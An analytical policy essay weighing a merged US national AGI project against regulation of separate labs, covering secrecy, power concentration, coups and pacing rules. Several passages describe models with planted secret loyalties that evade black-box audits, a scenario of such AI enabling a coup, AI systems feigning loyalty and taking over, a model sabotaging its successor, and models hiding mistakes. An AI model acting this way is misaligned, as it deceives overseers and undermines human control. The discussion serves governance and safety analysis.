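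Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build a bomb. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the Germans were far from building one. Rotblat heard that Germany had given up, and left at the end of the year. By his own account, security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

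The Manhattan Project's remaining scientists carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and tested the first bomb that July. The United States still had a military reason to continue because it was at war with Japan. But the original reason, fear of a German bomb, had disappeared, and most of the scientists never openly discussed whether to stop. If an AGI project began because of a Chinese programme that turned out not to exist, its leaders could also find new reasons to go on, and secrecy could keep staff from learning that the first reason was false.

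### Secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved atomic energy from the army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Scientists had campaigned hard against military control. But the Commission went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons, so putting civilians in charge of AGI would not guarantee peaceful work.

The Act also made nearly all information about atomic weapons and their materials secret until the Commission chose to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because nobody has to decide to classify it. *RJISSF Roundtable 15-11*, in which historians discuss Wellerstein's book, says the purpose of nuclear secrecy is to protect the government's ownership and monopoly of the weapons.

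The rule can apply to people who have never worked for the government. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials used it to classify privately produced information as recently as 2001. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article by Howard Morland, a journalist who had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, so the higher courts never decided whether the rule violates free speech.

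No American law makes AI research secret in this way. Ordinary classification, under President Obama's 2009 order, covers only information the government owns, produces or controls. A national project could therefore classify its own discoveries but not those of a university. But if it hired most of the leading researchers, their best work would become secret without any new law.

### What classification would change for AI safety

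Suppose the project's researchers discover that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. Publishing the result would let every other developer check its own models within weeks, but if the project classified it, universities, companies and foreign labs would keep using the method. Chinese developers would be among them, and Americans could also be harmed if a Chinese developer lost control of its AI.

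Some findings would be harder to release, because a paper explaining how a model deceives its testers might also explain how to train a more capable one. Officials who had to decide quickly would have reason to refuse, since they could get into trouble for releasing a secret, while people might never connect an accident abroad with a paper they had withheld.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI accidents are likely to be subtler and harder to prevent than nuclear weapons accidents, because AI systems adapt. If so, secrecy could do more harm in an AGI project than it did in the Manhattan Project, since researchers would depend more on others to find their mistakes.

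Independent evaluation would suffer too, though not necessarily as much as critics fear. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each outside team that studies the public version has a 2 percent chance of finding it. A classified project would admit far fewer teams, but it could let them see the weights and the training records:

| Who tests the model | Chance that each team finds the fault | Chance that at least one team does |
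|---|---|---|
| 100 outside teams, public version | 2% | 87% |
| 5 cleared teams, public version | 2% | 10% |
| 5 cleared teams, full access | 20% | 67% |
| 10 cleared teams, full access | 20% | 89% |

These figures are invented and assume that the teams work independently. In this example, a few inspectors could replace many outsiders, but only if they had much better access. Inspectors with similar training might all miss the same fault. The inspectors also could not tell the public if the project ignored their findings.

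Whistleblowers in a national project would face much greater risks. If the safety document that Aschenbrenner says cost him his job at OpenAI had been classified, he could have gone to prison for sharing it. American law has no public-interest defence for people who leak secrets. Whistleblowers can instead take a complaint to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, and in some cases to the intelligence committees in Congress. These routes are useful to someone who trusts the inspectors, but they depend on officials passing the complaint on. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine.

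Aschenbrenner would also give researchers less freedom to leave. He does not say how, but this could include limits on whom they work for next or where they travel. Even those who left freely could say little about their reasons. People with access to the most sensitive secrets usually have to submit their writing for official review for the rest of their lives. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over the profits from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim that the book contained any secrets. An AGI researcher who resigned and wanted to publish something like *Situational Awareness* might need the project's permission.

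### The case for some secrecy

Defenders of a national project can point to harm from openness. In August 1945 Groves approved the publication of an official history of the bomb, partly to show scientists what they could discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the Hanford reactors. Groves cut this from the second edition, but the Soviets compared the two editions and noticed the change.

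Secrecy could also help safety. Nobody should publish the exact questions that lead a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. Before the army took over, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly rejected graphite and relied on very scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them, but Fermi's decision shows that researchers can withhold one dangerous result without hiding everything else.

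Secret talks can even make peace easier. Zaidi and Dafoe mention President Nixon's approach to China, which might have failed if hostile voters had heard about it too early. A government could use similar talks to explore a joint pause on AI.

Defenders can also reply that Congress has better means of oversight than in 1944, when it had to rely on a few briefings. The 1946 Act set up a joint committee with a legal right to know what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing, and both houses have had permanent intelligence committees since the 1970s. Members of the intelligence committees could question an AGI project's leaders in private and cut its budget.

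But such committees may not want to slow a project down. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, secretly recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the joint committee, pressed Truman to go ahead, and Truman did. The public had little chance to hear the advisers' reasons before he decided.

Members of Congress who do object may be unable to say so publicly. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was false, but he could not say so without revealing classified information. The public found out in June, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's collection of phone records.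 Congress ended the bulk collection of those records in 2015.

Private labs are secretive too. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that they had stopped publishing many of their most important methods. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the policy after journalists exposed it. A national project would replace companies that are already partly secret, some of which already sell to the military, as the Anthropic dispute showed.

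Company secrets are easier for outsiders to uncover than a government project's. Employees who reveal them may lose their jobs or face a lawsuit, but they usually don't risk prison for talking to a reporter. Courts and regulators can demand documents, and Congress can require labs to publish their safety tests. The government, however, can often refuse to produce evidence in court by arguing that disclosure would harm national security.

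Congress could reduce this difference when creating a project. It could reverse the 1946 rule for safety research, so that findings and accident reports became public after a fixed time unless an independent panel agreed to keep them secret. It could also let inspectors publish their overall judgement of a model's safety without the details. Neither rule would require the project to reveal its weights or best training methods. Both would be hard to enforce on officials who believed they were in a race for national survival.

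## Would it put too much power in one state?

Forethought opposes a merger mainly because it could concentrate power, giving a small group so much capability that others could no longer check it. In the worst case, a few people with exclusive control of superintelligence could take over the country and never have to give up power.

### How a merger would concentrate power

Suppose lab A trains its assistant to slightly favor politicians who support A. Researchers at lab B have equally good models, know what to look for and have a motive to expose a competitor. They test A's assistant and publish what they find, and A loses customers. If A and B merged, the people best able to catch the project doing this would all work for it. Competing labs also have a reason to prove that their systems serve users rather than the developer, which a project with no competitors would not need to do.

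Merging the labs would also weaken everyone outside the project by reducing their access to advanced AI. Competition pushes companies to release better products sooner and charge less for them, but a single project could keep its best model to itself for as long as it liked. Even a short delay could matter a great deal. If AI research ran ten times faster than it does today, a model that the public received six months late would be five years behind by today's standards.

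The project would also be closer to the President than any company is. Forethought points out that there is only one President, who has limited time. The President might not be able to supervise five labs closely, but could speak to the director of a single project every day. That relationship could give the director access to the state's money, spies and legal powers, and the President access to the AI. With several labs, more people could refuse a President's request.

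### Why seizing power takes so many people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coup leaders need soldiers who will obey them, or at least stay out of the way, and officials who will keep the government running afterwards.

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops into parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Members of parliament got into the building and voted against the decree within three hours. The Constitutional Court later credited the protesters and the reluctance of the soldiers and police with making that vote possible.

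Officials can refuse orders too. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

Robots that fully replaced soldiers would hesitate to carry out inhumane orders only if someone had trained them to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in the technology newsletter Platformer, wrote that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people will be. An autocrat with AI would not face those limits. Someone plotting a coup would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other troops did not intervene.

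Military robots could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when the army bought them. Forethought imagines a president who, during a crisis with a foreign power, insists as commander-in-chief that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the president and the law, but in the rush never decide what the robots should do when the two conflict. Even careful developers would find that hard to decide, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and the robots would have to follow one or the other.

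Ordinary people would lose much of their influence as well. Citizens can resist a bad government by going on strike, and a government that relies on taxes has a reason to keep them prosperous. Forethought compares a government funded by income from AI to the governments of some oil-rich countries, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI, leaving nobody who could betray the regime.

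All of this requires AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. A plotter with exclusive access to superhuman AI might secretly build a new force, even if the army had no robots. But seizing the army's own forces by hacking would work only if it had already deployed autonomous weapons widely.

### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users or the public but really works for one person. Forethought compares such a model to a spy. The head of an AI project is the most likely person to create one, especially after AI has replaced the human researchers who might notice. The first models with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to every model they helped build.

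In one of Forethought's scenarios, the US government merges all frontier development in 2030 and puts a scientist called Reeves in charge. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, so he has his AI systems make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect the secret loyalty, and the army deploys the systems in its drones and tanks. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

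Inspectors might well miss a loyalty like this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a hidden loyalty to one politician, and black-box tests mostly failed to detect it.

A single project would make the problem worse. Nobody outside it would know as much about how to hide a loyalty in a model or detect one, and its own AI auditors might have the same loyalty as the models they were checking. With several labs, the government could use one lab's models to watch another's.

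Buying military AI from several labs would also help, but only against some plots. Suppose each lab's systems have a 5 percent chance of being secretly disloyal. With one supplier, the chance that the whole army is compromised is 5 percent. With three unrelated suppliers, there is a 0.7 percent chance that at least two are compromised, but a 14 percent chance that at least one is. So three suppliers are safer if a plotter needs most of the army, but more dangerous if a third of it would be enough.

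### Power without a coup

Even a project whose leaders never broke a law could have too much power. One critic compares a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enough power to rule the world and corrupts even people who mean to use it well. The critic argues that power would corrupt the project's leaders because they would no longer need other people's cooperation, which is part of why most people behave decently. The project would also attract people who wanted power. The critic also thinks it is wrong for everyone else to live at the mercy of one organisation, even a kind one.

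The critic calls this case deliberately one-sided and accepts that a single project might still be the best choice. The argument also applies to any sole winner, including a private lab. Several labs would spread the power more widely, unless they colluded.

Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any other dramatic event. As Qureshi summarises her view, laws, elections and the threat of strikes might still exist but no longer have much effect, because the people in charge would no longer need human workers even for their largest projects.

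### Would a chief executive be any safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for state control is that private control would be worse. In Situational Awareness, he points out that the American military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country. Americans guard against this through a single chain of command and the constitutional checks on it, not by letting private companies own nuclear weapons. He thinks superintelligence should come under the same system.

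Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if the first lab to automate its research got far ahead of its competitors, the police and army might have to rely on that company's AI to protect the country from that same AI. The company could also refuse to sell its best models and use them to develop weapons.

Forethought agrees with part of this. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first AGI project might become so powerful that it effectively governed the world, it would be better for a government to lead it. Company boards were not designed to control political power, and a company's AI would probably answer to its chief executive, or at best to its largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Forethought does not claim that this argument about one scenario settles the matter overall.

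Today, a lab's staff can also restrain its leaders. *Machine organizations* argues that employees hold most of the power at OpenAI because they can stop working. They used this power in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, though they were defending a chief executive against the board that was supposed to control him. Once AI does the research, nobody will be left to make such a threat. Jailing a manager might also make little difference to what the lab does.

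A national project would lose its human staff in the same way, but the other checks on it would be different:

| Check | On a private lab | On a national project |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Can refuse to work until AI replaces them | Can refuse to work until AI replaces them |
| **Rival labs** | Can expose its faults and take its customers | None in the country |
| **Police and army** | Can enter the lab and take control | Answer to the President, who also directs the project |
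| **Courts** | Can rule against the lab, and officials can enforce the ruling | Can rule against the project, but need its own government to obey |
| **Congress** | Can regulate it | Can regulate it and cut its budget |
| **Voters** | Have no direct say | Can replace the President |

A private lab is less likely than a national project to become all-powerful, because it starts without an army and the government can watch it and step in. If it did, its leaders would have less right to rule than an elected government. Aschenbrenner is right that the state needs enough authority to stop a lab. But if the state also owns the only lab, no stronger institution can step in when the project's leaders abuse their power.

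Both sides assume somebody would stay in control of the AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects AGI to absorb power rather than give it to its builders. Forethought also warns that people might stage a coup with AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal, and then lose power to those systems.

### Would constitutional checks hold?

The United States has held a presidential election every four years since 1788, even during the Civil War, and no president has stayed in office by force. No company board has a comparable record. Constitutional checks have protected unpopular minorities less well. In 1942 the government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. The Supreme Court upheld their removal two years later.

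This record comes from a time when every government needed many people to carry out its orders. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which supports a national effort, concedes that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. Each could weaken as the project grew.

Congress could restrain the project by cutting its budget, but only while the project needed public money. If the project could sell AI services worth trillions of dollars, its leaders might no longer need Congress's support. Forethought therefore suggests limiting the project's right to earn money and to spend it on lobbying or media companies.

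The courts might be too slow. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its systems in March 2026, and the case was still unresolved in December. At ten times today's pace, research would make more than seven years' worth of progress in those nine months. Elections might also come too late, and voters can't punish a government for actions they don't know about.

*Liberty by Design*, a paper on ways to strengthen democracy against AI-enabled tyranny, argues that new laws would not be enough to control an executive branch powered by superintelligence. It proposes that Congress and the courts use AI themselves, so that a few people could check far more of the government's work. This could help a great deal, but after a merger the overseers would have to get their best AI from the project they were overseeing. If the project's AI had a secret loyalty, the AI assistants it supplied to the overseers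 might have the same one. Congress could use an older or foreign model instead, but might then be unable to understand what the project was doing.

Constitutional checks would probably still work in the project's early years, when it needed people, money and chips from outside, but they would weaken as it came to need fewer of these outside resources.

### What would change Forethought's mind?

Forethought concludes in its note on merging the labs that centralization is "probably net bad", but that the overall effect is very unclear. Forethought is more certain that nobody should be confident that merging would be good.

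Forethought lists seven ways its judgement could be wrong. The government might be able to protect one project but not several. Regulators might fail to restrain competing companies, or China might be unable to speed up much in response to a merger. Somebody might design a single project that reliably shared its AI and could not support a coup. A good national project might be easier to achieve than good rules for several companies, or a merger might be unavoidable. Finally, losing control of AI or letting world-ending technology spread might be so much more likely, or so much worse, than dictatorship that it should decide the matter.

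Suppose a merger would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth but raise the risk of a lasting dictatorship from 3 to 6 percent, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10 percent, the merger lowers it by two percentage points, which is less than the three points it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If it starts at 50 percent, the merger lowers it by ten points. The two effects balance when the starting risk is 15 percent. Forethought's paper puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which on these invented figures would be a reason to reject the merger, while many people who are more worried about AI would accept it.

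The result also depends on whether a merger would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Forethought doubts it would help much. Barnett and Scher worry far more than Forethought about losing control, but they consider the danger high with or without a national project. If they are right, that danger is not a good reason to accept the extra risk of dictatorship.

Forethought thinks the quality of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly or a carefully limited public body. But Forethought has not seen a design that looks strong enough, and asks what would stop a project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power.

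### Could a single project be made safe?

Forethought admits in its report on coups that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks they would still help. Removing them would take time and alert other people, and some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Powerful people also have a reason to agree on safeguards early, while none of them knows who will end up in control.

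One option is Forethought's narrow project, which would do only pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) and safety tests, and leave private companies to adapt and sell its models. Only the project could train a larger model, so the companies would not race to build the most advanced ones. The project could not deal with the public, charge customers monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying. But it would still have the strongest models in the country, and would need some of them for its own research.

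A later President might order the project to stop sharing. The companies would fight the order because they would lose their business, and millions of their customers would fight it too. But the companies would depend on the project for every new model. Forethought considers a rule that requires sharing less reliable than competition, because a company has to keep selling good products to survive, while a government can change its policy.

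Forethought also suggests making a leading lab sell the weights of older models, trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) of its best one. Forethought proposed this to stop one lab from pulling too far ahead of others, but Congress could require the same of a national project. Buyers would be a year behind if effective compute were growing tenfold a year, but only a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month, so the rule would keep working as progress sped up.

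A government could stop future sales, but it would find it very hard to recover weights that buyers had already copied, so weight-sharing is harder to undo than most safeguards. It also gives thieves more places to steal from, which would reduce one of the main benefits of a merger. Cotra would require labs to sell access to any model they use internally. That would close the gap completely while access lasted, but the developer could cut buyers off at any time because they would not have the weights.

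Aschenbrenner proposes that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, which would help keep out obviously unfit people. But senators would be judging candidates who did not yet have the power that might corrupt them. Presidents can also fill many such posts with acting officials for 210 days or more, which could cover most of an intelligence explosion.

The board of experts that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have a continuing role. One model is the board that oversees nuclear weapons plants, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from the same party. The AGI board would need a supermajority to approve the riskiest steps. It would judge only technical safety, not how the government used its AI, to avoid concentrating power in the board itself. It could therefore reject a dangerous model but not a plan to use a safe one against the President's opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse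 leaves the wider problem of power concentration to others.

A President could not abolish such a board without Congress, but might be able to remove its members. Hastings-Woodhouse also uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners without cause.

Splitting command would deal more directly with the danger of a coup. Forethought suggests having different officers control different groups of autonomous weapons, or requiring several officials to approve any large operation, perhaps with a court able to veto it. *America's Superintelligence Project* proposes a system similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear system is a poor model for this because the President alone can order a launch, even though two people must act together at several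 stages of it. A closer model would be a bank vault that opens only when several people use their keys.

If a split command existed only on paper, a President could abolish it with a new order. The split would be harder to get around if developers trained the models to refuse improper orders, because someone would have to retrain them. Cotra wants AI companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have an outside body check that they have done so. But this is not enough where no law applies, and Platformer reported in 2026 that essentially no federal laws governed military AI.

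Forethought also puts some hope in contracts, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. In 2026, the Pentagon tried to remove limits from its $200 million contract with Anthropic (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* points out that the Pentagon had already agreed to those limits. Anthropic kept them and lost the military's business. In a national project, the government would be both supplier and customer, so nobody could refuse such a change.

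Foreign governments could refuse, which is why *AGI and World Government* argues instead for a project run by several democracies. If one of them became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country's votes would reflect its size but stay fixed, so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The rules would be temporary, like those governments adopted in 1964 for Intelsat, a shared satellite network, and replaced in 1973.

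The United States could leave such a partnership, just as it largely abandoned nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. But allies have more leverage in AI than Britain had then. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Neither company answers to the President or Congress, and their governments could cut off supplies to a project that broke its promises. The threat would be effective for as long as the project needed new chips.

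## Could rules for several companies give the same safety?

If the government could make every American lab slow down together, merging the labs would do little more to stop the race. In Gan's model, a common rule limiting capability research removes the same pressure to hurry as a merger would, while keeping the labs separate.

The labs would still be tempted to break the rule. By Gan's figures, a lab that secretly finished a month ahead of the others would raise its expected value by about 2.75 percent, mostly by improving its odds of winning the market, and lose less than 0.1 percent from the extra danger. A merger would remove that temptation because there would be no American rival left to beat, whereas a rule would rely on inspectors and penalties to contain it.

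Restraint by one lab reduces risk much less than either. If only one of three labs keeps to the rule's limit, the reduction in risk is about 27 percent of what the rule would achieve. With a gentler limit, that share is only slightly higher. If one lab cuts its capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do it. In the model, a voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

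### Audits without a speed limit

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. Because the Accord does not limit the speed of development, each lab gains as much from hurrying as before, and the race does not slow down.

Audits could still reduce the danger. If they led every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs kept their old pace, but because haste would be less dangerous, they would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute. With the same safety spending and a common rule, the chance would be 4 percent.

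The labs in Gan's model lose no income when they take chips from their customers, so they can speed up very cheaply. Real labs need that income, so the model probably makes audits look weaker than they are. The Accord doesn't call for 25 percent or any other share, though.

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability results immediately, no lab could get ahead by doing more research, and all would slow to the coordinated pace without a direct limit on speed. In practice, labs would be tempted to publish late or keep their best results secret. Foreign labs could also read everything published, which would give away the lead that supporters of a merger want to protect.

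### Limits on compute or limits on risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four kinds of limit that the government could place on separate companies:

| Limit | What companies would have to do | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | Use all their compute to serve customers | They could prepare training data to use later |
| **Compute shares** | Use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, before the systems are most dangerous |
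| **Older models** | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| **Risk cap** | Keep their estimated risk of catastrophe below a monthly limit | The estimates depend on judgement |

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best of these if the government can run it well. The cap builds on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which Hastings-Woodhouse would require inside a national project. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

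Under the proposed cap, several outside assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees have. Each would estimate the company's risk over a coming period, and the government would limit the weighted average of the estimates. Suppose the limit is 1 percent a month and three equally weighted assessors estimate company A's risk at 0.5, 1 and 3 percent. The average is 1.5 percent, so A must slow down or add safeguards. If the government replaced the most worried assessor with one who estimated 0.5 percent, A could carry on unchanged.

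A risk cap rewards precautions that a compute limit would not. A company could meet the cap by withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor, or by using a less efficient training method that made the model's reasoning easier to check.

In the AI Futures Project's example, this regime lowers the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. That is roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, whereas American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The example's figures are guesses meant to illustrate the proposal. Gan took the 75 percent from the same example, so Gan's figure is not independent evidence.

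By late November, Westover (2026), a contributor to the Project's own blog, was arguing against using this method yet. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* criticises a version in which auditors block a company when its safety case is unconvincing, and compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under pressure might approve weak ones, and companies would carry on with official approval. A thief could also take a lab's research before the lab released anything that an auditor could block.

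Westover prefers simpler limits for now, such as a cap on compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) explain how such a cap could work. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checked them. In their illustration, a company reduces capability research from 64 to about 20 percent of its compute and gives most of the freed chips to customers. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more lasting.

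### What the labs have offered

The heads of the labs now say in public that AI is advancing too fast. In Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Amodei also promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, like an employee's, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Say No?*

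Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and wider controls on the pace of development. The government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model and from using or training it internally.

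For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has begun an experimental 14-day wait, which would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

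Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that it will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. The delay may cost Anthropic a lot commercially but do very little to slow the industry.

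The labs' proposals are still far from a working rule. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so supporters can promise benefits that may never arrive and opponents can attack ideas nobody has proposed. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

### When rivals hold back on their own

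Under some conditions, profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whether they do depends on how the gains from racing compare with the risk of getting ahead of safety research.

Suppose the firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if both develop at full speed, but safety research can keep up with only half that speed. If both slow down to match safety research, their profits grow by 10 percent a year with no risk of disaster. Racing adds ten percentage points of growth, so slowing down is more profitable only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10 percent a year.

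Firms race when the risk is low, and permanent racing makes no sense when the risk is high. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Two labs in that middle range might slow down simply because each could see that the other had. Faster safety research and more patient investors also make restraint more likely.

Firms can hold back more easily if each can see immediately when another speeds up. A firm that breaks away then gains almost nothing, because its rivals start racing too. But a firm that can hide its progress for six months can build a six-month lead before anyone responds. Labs already use models internally before releasing them, so hidden progress is a serious weakness in any voluntary arrangement.

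The model also assumes that both labs agree on how dangerous the technology is. If lab A puts the annual risk at 20 percent and lab B puts it at 2 percent, B may race even though it can see everything A does. A merger would settle the disagreement by putting one person in charge, but that person might also think the risk is low.

### Who could stop a lab?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that AI needs several partly independent centres of control, each able to refuse developers something. A regulator can withhold permission, investors can withhold money, cloud companies can withhold chips, and a hospital can decline to buy a model that nobody outside the lab has checked. If one fails to act, another still might.

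Rosenbacke and colleagues think the evaluators that Anthropic has invited into its offices are too weak. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they watch, but the bank does not choose whether to pay them, and they can move from questions to warnings to orders. An evaluator who can only publish a report has none of these powers. They want all the labs to pay into a common fund for supervisors with the power to stop a large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of AI agents outside a sealed test environment.

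The labs disagree about the power to block a release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework cannot block a release. Under Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, the government could block or reverse one. ARI proposed in August that the government should also fine companies that break the rules and, in some cases, assign auditors, which would make it harder for a lab to shop for a lenient one.

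Legal powers help only if regulators use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years without using their strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A contract with the labs would be weaker still, since a company could withdraw when a supervisor ordered a costly stop. The researchers therefore expect that lasting control will need a law. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, and they say their theory does not prove the arrangement would work.

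A merger would make it easier to order a stop, but it would not make the director willing to do so. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would need the same independence, access and legal authority as an outside regulator, and would have to use them against a project run by its own government. The project would also have no investors or competitors to apply pressure if the board gave in.

Regulation has a different weakness, favouritism. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company they disliked. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a real concern. A compute cap gives officials less room for this because the same percentage applies to every company. A merger would prevent favouritism between labs, but only by replacing them all with one project under the same officials.

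### Antitrust law

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If labs A and B privately agreed to release nothing until September, a customer could sue them for holding back a better product, even if they did it for safety. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

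The labs might win such a case. Under Justice Department guidance that Gan cites, officials assess qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. A shared testing standard would be much easier to defend than an agreement on prices. Still, cautious lawyers might advise a lab against any agreement on the pace of development while the law was unclear.

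If Congress set the limit itself, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the labs would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. A private merger would face a bigger antitrust problem than a joint pause, since antitrust law also forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and this one would end competition between the leading labs. Congress would probably have to exempt it. Antitrust is therefore a reason for Congress to set the limit rather than leave it to a voluntary deal, but it gives little reason to merge the labs instead.

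Some critics worry that limits on AI development would protect today's leading companies from newcomers. Large companies can also afford compliance costs that would ruin small ones. A merger would restrict competition even more, since it would work only if the government stopped anyone else from training a frontier model.

### Hidden progress

A lab could report a modest research budget and train a stronger model in secret. The logs that Larsen and Dean propose would make this harder, but auditors would still have to distinguish capability research from safety research, and the same experiment can advance both. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research they count towards their safety quota. A lab that disguised capability research as safety work would then have to share its discoveries with all its competitors.

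A merger would solve much of this problem between American labs. Concealment from Congress or China would remain, as would dangers that the developers themselves had missed. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from their AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, even though they had full access to their own systems.

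### Is regulation too slow?

Aschenbrenner objects to regulation because he thinks an intelligence explosion would move too fast for it. Amodei, who supports regulation, also sees this problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

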